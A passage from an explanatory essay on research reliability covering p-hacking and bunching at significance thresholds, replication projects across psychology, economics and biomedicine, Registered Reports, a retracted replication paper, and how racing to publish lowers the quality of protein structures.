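Part of the bunching may come from rounding. If an article prints an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, a reader will calculate a z-statistic of exactly 2. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.86 to 2.16, so rounding moves some results from below 1.96 to above it. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment also titled *Methods Matter*, corrected for rounding. The evidence of bunching at the 5% threshold then disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes accepted the correction in their reply, *Methods matter* (2022), and called the result for difference-in-differences their "shakiest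 finding".

### Why bunching cannot rank the methods

Simonsohn, one of the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment, had reviewed the 2020 article for its journal and disagreed with its main conclusion. He argued in a Data Colada blog post, *p-hacking fast and slow* (Simonsohn, 2020), that more bunching does not mean more p-hacking.

In slow p-hacking, each new analysis changes the p-value only a little. An economist with a p-value of 0.09 might drop 57 of her 25,000 observations and get nearly the same p-value. If she keeps making small changes until she crosses 0.05, she will land just below it. In fast p-hacking, the p-value can change a lot from one analysis to the next. An experimenter who tries 14 ways of persuading people to vacuum their couches can compare many different pairs, and might get 0.72 from one pair and 0.001 from the next. The first significant result could lie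 anywhere below 0.05. In Simonsohn's simulations, both kinds raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking produced a cluster of results near the threshold.

Simonsohn suspected that fast p-hacking is more common in experiments, which would make randomized trials look cleaner than they are. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes answered that researchers running trials have more collaborators, register their plans and report to funders. Simonsohn thought these were good arguments, but replied that registration often leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. One registered trial he looked up listed eight "primary" outcomes, including income, nutrition and labour supply. His main point was that nobody knows how common each kind of p-hacking is under each method, so nobody can infer the amount of p-hacking from the amount of bunching.

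Later econometric work supports this conclusion but changes part of the reasoning. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, pointed out that a researcher who stops at the first significant result always leaves a jump at the threshold, even when the tests are unrelated. The significant p-values may be spread evenly, but there are still too many of them relative to the insignificant ones. Comparing the number of test statistics on either side of 1.96 can therefore detect some fast p-hacking.

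A researcher who runs every analysis and reports the best one is much harder to detect than one who stops at the first significant result, because their p-values have no particular reason to fall near 0.05. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) compares the two habits in a regression with two possible control variables. Switching to the second control only when the first gives no significant result creates a break in the distribution of p-values at the threshold, while trying both and reporting the smaller p-value shifts the whole distribution towards small values, which most tests miss.

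Sometimes no test could succeed. In one of Faridani's examples, the true effects vary from study to study along a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. Each researcher gets two estimates of the same effect, with normal errors, and reports the larger:

reported result = true effect + larger of two errors

Honest researchers who each report a single estimate would produce exactly the same distribution of results as the p-hacked field if their true effects were distributed like the larger of two such errors. Each result is the sum of a true effect and an error, and these would only have swapped distributions, so no analysis of the published z-statistics could tell the two fields apart. If the two errors are independent, the p-hacked field appears to have an average effect of 0.56 standard errors, although the real average is zero.

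Faridani also devised a test that measures how far the distribution of published results is from any that honest reporting could produce. He applied it to 19,155 results from the 2020 dataset and found distortion for all four methods, including randomized trials, regardless of how he treated rounding. He found none in 17,680 results from large medical trials. Medical researchers may have reported more honestly, or they may have selected results in ways the test can't detect.

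Very large samples make the threshold even less useful. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found little consistent bunching in research on pupils' lost learning, where some studies used millions of observations from commercial learning platforms. With that much data, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so a researcher who wanted a more dramatic result would not need to push a p-value below 0.05.

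### Before the journal sees the paper

Bunching in published articles could come from authors or from journals that prefer significant results. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, examined papers before and after review. They collected 20,206 tests from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading economics journal, between 2013 and 2018. The sample included papers the editors rejected, with or without review, and the first and final drafts of accepted papers.

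Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found that results in first submissions already bunched at the 10% and 5% significance thresholds. Editors seemed to remove some of the excess. Near the 10% threshold, results in papers they rejected without review were about 14 percentage points more likely to be significant than results in papers they sent to reviewers. Reviewers, by contrast, tended to favour significant results. Near the 5% threshold, results in papers they strongly favoured were about eight points more likely to be significant than results in papers they wanted to reject, though this estimate was imprecise. Bunching was similar in the first and final drafts of accepted papers. After the researchers adjusted for paper and author characteristics, accepted papers showed no more bunching than rejected ones.

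So this journal's reviewers did not create the bunching. Reviewers at other journals could still have caused it, since economists often try a higher-ranked journal first and revise the paper after a rejection. Rounding is also a problem. After correcting for it, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found almost no evidence of p-hacking in a set of formal tests, although the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed.

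They also surveyed economists who had published in leading journals, and 143 of the 561 they invited completed the survey. These are the shares who said they had done each thing at least once in the previous five years:

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported only some of the outcomes they had examined | 46% |
| Reported only some of their analyses or experiments | 45% |
| Stopped a study after finding no effect | 30% |
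| Held back a paper after finding no effect | 27% |
| Collected more data after analysing what they had | 26% |
| Chose control variables after seeing the results | 24% |
| Changed the hypothesis to fit the results | 24% |
| Excluded or reclassified data after seeing what difference it made | 17% |

Some of these practices are harmless if the author discloses them, and a paper can't include every analysis. On the other hand, people may under-report habits they find embarrassing.

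Two of the practices, stopping a study and holding back a paper, involve no p-hacking. An author who tests each idea once and abandons the insignificant ones also produces too many results above the threshold. Elliott and colleagues note that researchers generally can't distinguish this selection from p-hacking using published p-values without further assumptions. So although the submission data show that much of the distortion originates with authors, they don't show how much of it came from repeated analysis.

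These findings also don't rule out that journals contribute to the problem. On average, the economists rated the importance of significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10. Each extra point was associated with a rise of eight percentage points in the probability that an economist had stopped a study or held back a paper after finding no effect. If authors expect journals to reject insignificant results, they may discard those results themselves, leaving journals few to reject.

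### The person, the journal and the search

In the 2011 simulations, a computer drew random numbers, ran the analyses and counted a success if any of them was significant. This produced a false-positive rate of 61% with no researcher seeking a publication, so a rate this high does not require career pressure.

The rate of significant results rose because the computer picked among the 72 analyses according to which results were significant. If it had picked one at random before looking at the data, about 5% of its results would have been significant, the same as for one planned test.

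A journal that accepts only significant results can fill its pages with false findings, as in the earlier example of 1,000 researchers with permanent jobs, but this selection doesn't change the 5% error rate of each study. That rate rises only if someone searches for a significant result, which authors may do because they expect the journal to be selective.

The evidence on whether career pressure contributes to distortion is mixed. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues found less distortion in papers by older and tenured economists, as one would expect if career pressure mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes found no link between distortion and the prestige of an author's university, and a U-shaped relation between distortion and experience. Among submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, results near the 5% threshold were seven percentage points more likely to be significant when all the authors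 had tenure than when none did, but the standard error was also about seven points, so the real difference could be in either direction. Tenure is also an imperfect test, because tenured professors still care about their reputations and may be attached to their theories.

Career pressure could still make researchers run more analyses, and going from five independent analyses to twenty raises the chance of at least one false positive from 23% to 64%.

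## The replication crisis and the Registered Reports experiment

Researchers can't tell from published p-values how many findings are false, because an honest field and a p-hacked one can produce the same distribution of results. They learn more by repeating old studies with new data, which the original researchers had no chance to search through. Several large projects have done this since 2011, and many of the findings did not replicate. Scientists call this the replication crisis, and they disagree about its causes.

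Some journals have responded with Registered Reports, which they accept based on the research question and methods before anyone knows the results. Their authors still need publications for their careers, but a significant result no longer helps them get published.

### Repeating published studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Its 270 researchers chose the studies from articles published in three leading journals in 2008, usually taking the last experiment in an article and one key result from it. They used the original materials when they could get them, asked the original authors to review each plan, and made the plans public before collecting data.

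Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect effects of the published size, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if every effect was real and accurately estimated, but only 35 did. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Results with stronger original evidence also replicated more often. Of those with an original p-value below 0.001, 63% were significant again, compared with 18% of those above 0.04.

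Camerer and colleagues ran two similar projects in economics and social science. In 2016 they reported on 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 of the experiments replicated. In 2018 they reported on 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals, and 13 replicated. The effects in those 13 were on average about three-quarters of their published size, while the effects in the other eight averaged close to zero.

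Drug companies had already raised doubts about cancer research. Bayer said it had confirmed 25% of the findings it checked, and Amgen 11%. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them. The researchers therefore openly repeated 50 experiments from 23 influential papers. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

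Errington, Denis and colleagues had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. Their *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that none of the experiments was described in enough detail to design a replication from the paper alone. For about a third of them, the original authors gave no help or never replied. Nobody knows whether the experiments that dropped out would have done better or worse than the 50 that remained.

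Results in famous papers might be unusually hard to replicate, since journal editors favor surprising findings. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative avoided this problem by choosing ordinary biomedical experiments from Brazil that used one of three common laboratory methods. In 2025 it reported 97 valid replications of 47 experiments, with a success rate between 15% and 45% depending on how success was defined.

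The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes replications of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. About half succeeded. According to DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026), the success rate ranged from roughly 43% to 63% across disciplines.

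| Project | What it repeated | Share that succeeded | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 positive results | 36% | 49% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 experiments | 61% | 66% |
| Social science, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% | about 50% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects reported as numbers | 40% | 15% (medians) |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 47 experiments | 15–45% | about 63% |
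| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 40% |

In the psychology, economics, social science and SCORE rows, a replication succeeded if it found a significant result in the original direction. The cancer figure counts effects that passed at least three of five tests. The table is therefore a poor guide to which field is most reliable, especially as the projects also chose their studies differently.

### What counts as a successful replication

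The Open Science Collaboration's own figure could have been anywhere from 36% to 68%:

| Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | 36% |
| The replicating team judges that it replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The two studies together are significant | 68% |

A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so it is wide for a small study and narrow for a large one. The third criterion can therefore be easier to meet with a small replication than with a large one. Suppose an original study reports a correlation of 0.40. A replication with 28 people finds a correlation of 0.05, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.41. Because the interval includes 0.40, the replication counts as a success even though it found almost no correlation. Another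 replication, with 403 people, finds a correlation of 0.25, which is strong evidence of a real effect. It counts as a failure because its interval, from 0.16 to 0.34, excludes 0.40. The psychologist Lakens (2016) thought the Collaboration was probably wrong to use this criterion at all.

Pooling the two studies has the opposite weakness, because the pooled result depends partly on the original one. If the original has a z-statistic of 3 and an equally large replication has one of 0.5, the combined value is 3.5 ÷ √2, or about 2.5. The pooled result is significant even though the replication alone has a p-value of 0.62. Any p-hacking in the original study also biases the pooled result.

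Comparing effect sizes avoids these cut-offs and gives the most consistent answer across the projects. Published effects were too large on average in every project, and in psychology 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original.

The SCORE teams also tried two easier checks that needed no new data. They could get the original data for only 24% of 600 papers. When they repeated the published analysis for 143 papers, 74% gave approximately the same result. For another 100 papers, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the original data, each choosing their own method to answer the original question. About 74% of these analyses led to the published conclusion, and 24% found no effect or were inconclusive. A finding can pass both checks and still fail to replicate with new participants, because a chance pattern in the original data remains there however many people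 analyse it.

### Were the replications faithful?

A replication can also fail because it was done badly. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the Collaboration had changed too much about the original studies. For example, one original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon.

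Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many failures such differences would cause by using data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories each tried to repeat the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and found that 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. By this standard, about 34 of the Collaboration's 100 replications would have failed even if every original effect had been real. They also noted that 59.7% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and 15.4% when they had not. In their view, the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

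Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, who had worked on the project, replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016) that the original researchers had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues criticized. A fourth study on the list had replicated successfully. Most of the researchers who did not endorse a plan had not responded, and others may have withheld endorsement because they doubted their own finding.

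Their best argument is that the failures ran mostly in one direction. If laboratories differ at random, a replication should overshoot the original effect about as often as it falls short. In the Many Labs comparison, the "replication" effect was larger in roughly half of the mismatches. In the Collaboration's data, only 5% of the replications had intervals wholly above the original effect. Random differences between laboratories can't produce that imbalance, although differences that systematically weakened the effects could.

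Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested that remaining possibility in *Many Labs 5*. They took ten of the replications whose plans had worried the original researchers, revised the plans, and had experts review them. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised versions with much larger samples. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 under the old plans and 0.05 under the revised ones, so fixing the problems the experts had found made almost no difference. Ten studies is a small number, but these were the ones where Gilbert's explanation should have been most likely to hold.

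Anderson and colleagues conceded that the 2015 data justified neither optimism nor pessimism about psychology as a whole. Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this concession in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*. But several later projects have found similar declines with different teams and different studies, so anyone who blames the declines on poor copying of the original studies would have to explain all of these results that way.

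### Small studies and missing results

Low power can explain much of the decline in effect sizes if journals also publish mainly significant results. If a study has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, it will reach significance only when luck makes the effect look larger than it is. Assuming normally distributed estimates, the significant results will overstate the effect by about 80% on average, compared with about 12% at 80% power. A careful replicator with no stake in the outcome will then find a smaller effect, as most of the projects did.

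This also misleads replicators, who use the published effect to plan their sample sizes. The Collaboration's 92% power depended on the original effect sizes being accurate. If each effect was real but half as large as published, the power would have been only about 39%, and a success rate of 36% would be unremarkable. But many of the failures should then have come close to significance. Instead, their p-values were spread almost evenly between 0.05 and 1, as one would expect if most of those effects were absent or tiny. The eight failures in the 2018 project also occurred despite much larger samples.

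Positive results are more likely than negative ones to be submitted and published, and this publication bias must have affected the original literature. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that psychology's very high rate of positive results is inconsistent with its low power. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would have positive results 80% of the time, but 97 of the Collaboration's 100 original studies had them. Either authors and journals left out many negative results, or p-hacking turned negative results into positive ones. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, prefers these explanations to the idea that all the theories are correct.

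### Can rare true hypotheses explain the failures?

The philosopher Bird (2021) argues in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* that even high-quality science could fail to replicate this often. If a field tests mostly false hypotheses, the 5% of them that pass a significance test by chance can outnumber the true ones that pass. Bird argues that people who are surprised by the failures have ignored the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

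The background example gives a way to check this. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 were true, and studies with 80% power produced 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If researchers repeat all 125 studies with 92% power, about 74 of the true findings will replicate. Each false finding has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction again, so about one of the 45 will replicate too. That makes 75 of 125, or 60%. Both of Camerer's projects found rates close to this, so Bird's explanation could account for them if about one hypothesis in ten was true.

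Psychology's 36% is harder to explain this way. If T is the share of the original positive findings that are true, then:

replication rate = 0.92 × T + 0.025 × (1 − T)

A rate of 36% gives a T of about 0.375. The share of hypotheses that must have been true before testing depends on how good the original studies were:

| Original studies | Share of tested hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|
| 80% power, no p-hacking | 4% |
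| 30% power, no p-hacking | 9% |
| 80% power, false-positive rate of 30.9% | 19% |

The last row uses the false-positive rate from the p-hacking simulations, in which a researcher could choose among outcomes, sample sizes and adjustments. The predicted number of failed replications is the same in all three rows, so the replication rate alone can't show whether psychologists were careful but tested unlikely hypotheses, or tested plausible ones carelessly.

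Some evidence does favour Bird. The Collaboration found that more surprising results replicated less often, as they should if surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true. In SCORE, forecasters using two different methods correctly predicted whether findings would replicate 76–78% of the time. But forecasters can also notice a small sample or a p-value of 0.048, so their success doesn't show that they were judging the hypotheses alone.

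After reading Bird's abstract, Twardy, who ran one of those forecasting projects, objected in *Misunderstanding the replication crisis* (2023) that a low base rate merely states the problem. This is a little unfair, since it matters for policy whether the false findings came from misconduct or from bold guesses. In *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* (2022), Autzen thinks Bird's argument is incomplete and that such a simple model leaves out important lessons about method.

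Bird's explanation also requires publication bias. If 4% of hypotheses were true, studies had 80% power and journals published all of them, about 92% of papers would report a negative result. Most negative results must therefore be missing from a literature that is 97% positive. They could have disappeared without any misconduct, but their absence would still reflect a reward rule that favours positive results.

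In *Failed replications only to be expected*, Bird recommends a stricter significance threshold, which larger studies across several centres would make practical. If 4% of hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise the share of positive findings that are true from about 40% to 87%. Keeping the same power would take roughly 70% more participants. He also hopes that better theories will eventually lead researchers to test more true hypotheses.

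### Accepting a paper before its results

A researcher who wants to publish a Registered Report first sends the journal an introduction and a detailed plan. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better test, and the editor then accepts or rejects the study. If the editor accepts it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan. Reviewers see the paper again at the end, mainly to check that the researcher did so.

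Registered Reports go further than preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data but submit the finished paper in the usual way. A researcher who preregisters a study, follows the plan and gets a null result may still be unable to publish it. Nosek and Lakens, in *Registered Reports*, complained that scientific culture gave researchers little reason to report negative results or repeat old studies, and presented the format as a partial solution.

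Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

This is a very large difference for a change that did not alter how researchers were hired or promoted. Researchers using either format needed publications, and many probably worked in the same departments. But Registered Reports remove both the journal's preference for positive results and the researcher's reason to p-hack, and Scheel and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from each.

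Researchers also chose the format themselves, which leaves room for other explanations. Someone who expects a null result has more to gain from guaranteed publication than someone who is confident of success. Researchers may also choose it for riskier hypotheses, or to check published findings they distrust. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 were replications, and 39% of these were positive, compared with 50% of the 30 that tested something new. Replications therefore explain a small part of the gap with ordinary papers.

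The other objections can explain why the rate in Registered Reports was low, but not why it was 96% in the ordinary literature. Ordinary studies with 80% power could not honestly reach that rate even if all their hypotheses were true. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the ordinary literature is distorted, but weaker evidence about how much Registered Reports improve a given researcher's behaviour. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still found relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to build a database of closely matched papers.

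The Registered Reports also provide a test of Bird's explanation. If only 4% of psychologists' hypotheses were true, about 8% of these papers should have been positive at 80% power, but 44% were. If the original studies in the Collaboration's sample had 30% power, and the replications had only 60% because the published effects were inflated, 19% of hypotheses would have to be true to account for the replication results. About 19% of Registered Reports should then be positive, still less than half the observed rate. The mismatch would be worse if researchers saved the format for risky ideas, as critics suggest. Reviewers might have screened out the most implausible hypotheses, so this doesn't refute Bird, but a shortage of true hypotheses is unlikely to be the main cause of psychology's failed replications.

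Researchers also have to follow their plan, or at least disclose any changes to it. In 2021, Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed their plans entirely. Of the rest, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Many changes are sensible, such as stopping early when too few volunteers turn up. But an undisclosed change to the exclusions or the statistical test gives researchers back some of the freedom that preregistration was meant to remove. Registered Reports should have less of this problem, because the reviewers already have the plan.

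### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine made registration compulsory, which avoids the problem of authors choosing whether to register. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, only 2 of 25 (8%) did.

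After ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, opened in 2000, investigators running these trials had to name their main outcome in advance. Earlier investigators could measure deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure and decide later which mattered most. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If investigators had been allowed to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

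As in Australia and Italy, the weakness is that other things also changed over the same years. Doctors had better standard treatments by 2000, so a new drug had less room to improve on them, and researchers may already have found the drugs with the largest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither a greater use of existing drugs as the comparison nor a decline in industry sponsorship easily explained the trend, according to beSpacific's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Increased over Time*. Investigators also had not simply begun to publish more of their null trials, since the BMJ (2015) reported that 88% of the trials were published.

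A successful heart drug surely helped these scientists' careers as much in 2010 as in 1990. If registration caused much of the drop, fixing the outcome in advance limited the damage without making anyone care less about success. The 12 trials that showed a benefit on another outcome suggest that investigators still had opportunities to highlight a favorable result, but readers could now see which result they had promised to report.

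### A retracted success story

*High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that the reforms worked. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated one another's studies, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications were statistically significant and that effects hardly shrank when another laboratory tested them. UC Santa Barbara, where some of the work took place, promoted the result as an "existence proof" that psychologists could make discoveries and replicate them at a very high rate.

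Bak-Coleman and Devezer wrote a critique, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica Hullman, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Alvin Roth's *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, claimed to have preregistered analyses that they had not, and chosen outcome measures "with knowledge of the data".

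The individual experiments may well replicate, but the researchers had not preregistered the analysis behind the paper's headline claim, that good practices had made the findings so reliable. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way, a problem that preregistration could not have solved. Large samples alone might have produced the high replication rate, or the laboratories might have picked effects that were easy to repeat.

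Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who had helped devise the Beatles experiment, co-wrote the paper. Few people knew more about how a choice made after seeing the data can mislead. Several of the co-authors had been well established for years, but they had a cause that the result would help. Their plans were on a public register, so Bak-Coleman and Devezer could compare them with the published paper. The journal's reviewers could have done the same before the journal accepted it.

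## Protein structures and the effect of racing to publish

Replication is expensive, and a failed attempt can still leave people arguing about who made the mistake. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have a cheaper check because they deposit each structure in a public archive that scores its technical quality the same way whether or not anyone publishes a paper about it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these scores to measure how much quality suffers when scientists race to be first.

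### How the archive scores a structure

The Protein Data Bank archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and had nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures there.

Scientists usually determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows crystals of the protein, often after many failed attempts, then fires X-rays at a crystal and records the pattern of spots they make. She builds a model of the protein's atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern well enough. She can save time by using poorer crystals, which give less sharp data, or by adjusting the model less, which leaves it less accurate.

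Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined three scores into one quality index:

- **Resolution** is the smallest distance that the X-ray data can distinguish, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms, scientists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of individual atoms mean nothing.
- **R-free** measures how badly the model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist sets aside before fitting it. A perfect model scores zero and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
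- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, usually because of an error in the model.

R-free measures how well a model fits held-out data, so a scientist can't easily improve it by fitting the model to noise. The archive calculates or verifies all three scores itself, and in 2014 it ran the same checks on its older structures.

The archive also records when the scientist collected her X-ray data and when she deposited the structure, which is usually around the time she submits her paper. The time between these dates covers modelling and writing but not growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step. Hill and Stein were therefore more cautious about their results on how long the work took than about their results on quality.

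### Important proteins, worse structures

Hill and Stein began with a model of a scientist deciding how long to work on a structure. Leaving aside the cost of delay itself, she chooses the number of months, m, that makes this as large as possible:

importance of the protein × quality after m months × expected share of the credit

Quality rises with m, but the scientist's expected share of the credit falls, because a rival may publish first. The protein's importance multiplies everything else, so it affects the best m only by attracting rivals. If the model is right, scientists will rush their work on the most important proteins and produce their worst structures there.

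To test this, Hill and Stein needed a measure of importance that did not depend on how well the scientist had done the work. They predicted each structure's citations from facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They started with more than 4,000 such variables and used a statistical procedure to pick the useful ones. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in how highly the structures ranked for citations, which is enough for comparing thousands of papers but far too little for judging a single one.

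They called this predicted rank a project's potential. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential structures had been in a race, meaning a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. The share was nearly four percentage points higher for high-potential structures. Structures typically took 1.8 years to finish, and scientists finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

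Important proteins might be harder to solve, as larger proteins usually are. Adjusting for size tripled the share of the variation in quality that Hill and Stein could explain, but reduced the effect of potential by only about 10%. Careless scientists might also prefer important proteins. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same head of laboratory, the gap in quality shrank to about half a standard deviation, so that preference may explain part of the result but not most of it.

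In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them, at random, that another team was probably working on the same thing. These scientists expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they were alone. They also planned fewer checks, such as repeating the key experiment, but the difference was only 3.4%. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and 10 of their 11 estimates pointed towards fewer checks. The true effect on checking could be larger, since people may not like to admit they would skip it, but it could also be smaller among the more than 90% of scientists who did not reply.

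### What losing a race costs

How much a scientist should rush to publish depends on how much credit the loser of a race gets. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished before either result came out. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the difference came from where the losing papers were published, since it fell to 4% when they adjusted for the journal.

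Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer. Less prestigious teams often beat more prestigious ones, and the outcome was hard to predict from what was known about the teams, which suggests that the difference was not simply due to the winners being better scientists to begin with.

Scientists think losing is much worse than this. The 822 structural biologists in another of Hill and Stein's surveys expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, but it was about 3% in the archive's data. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

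This mistake could cause a lot of rushing by itself. Suppose another month of work would raise a scientist's risk of losing the race from 10% to 15%. If losers get 21% fewer citations, the month would lower her expected citations by about 1%, so she should keep working if it would improve the structure by more than that. If she believes losers get 59% fewer, she will think the month would lower them by about 3%.

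Structural biologists used to limit these races themselves. When a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have since promised not to penalize authors for being scooped. This seems a sensible remedy, since much of the penalty comes from journals.

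In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, careful work suffers because the funder can't measure it. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but being able to measure quality doesn't help much if the rewards depend on something else, and journals still give scientists a strong reason to be first.

### Paying for the same structure twice

A rushed structure takes a lot of work to fix. Suppose a team could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months at 3.0. A second team that wants the better structure will usually have to grow new crystals, collect new data and spend the full year. Together they spend 18 months on what the first team could have done in 12. The difference can matter to drug designers, who by one rule of thumb need 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories did not reach that resolution.

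Other scientists do eventually replace many of the poor structures, on average after about three years. Hill and Stein estimated what this has cost by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one:

| What counts as a repeat | Number | Cost at $80,000 each | Cost at $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a full improvement in quality | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
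| All repeats | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $8.8 billion |

They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The higher count seems too high because it includes more than 30,000 repeats that did not improve quality. Even the lower count includes structures that somebody might have improved anyway as equipment got better. However, neither count includes the losses from waiting three years for a usable structure.

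AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes without experiments, has not yet made this spending unnecessary. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that scientists still solve structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold's predictions became available in 2021.

### Retractions and exaggerated results

Few other fields can score a finished project this way, so researchers have looked for the effects of career pressure less directly, for example by surveying scientists. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 80.2% of the medical academics surveyed said that pressure for tenure strongly influenced misconduct. But according to *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, analyses of the published literature have repeatedly failed to find the pattern one would expect from such surveys.

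In an early analysis, *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, Fanelli (2010) reported that papers from American states with more publications per head were more likely to support the hypothesis they tested. Two larger, later studies by Fanelli and colleagues mostly contradicted this finding.

*Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 retracted papers with the papers printed next to them in the same journals. Journals usually retract a paper because of misconduct. The study also examined 2,226 corrected papers, on the assumption that authors who correct their own mistakes are showing integrity.

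The second, by Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, looked for exaggeration in 3,042 meta-analyses from all areas of science. Within each meta-analysis, it checked which kinds of author reported larger effects than others who had studied the same question. These are the main results of the two studies:

| Characteristic of the authors | Retractions | Exaggerated effects |
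|---|---|---|
| Early in their careers | More | More |
| Highly productive or highly cited | Fewer | No more, sometimes fewer |
| In a country that pays cash for papers | More | No clear difference |
| In a country that ties careers to publications | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| In a country that ties university funding to publications | Fewer | Fewer |
| In a larger team | No clear difference | Fewer |
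| In a team spread over more countries | No clear difference | More |

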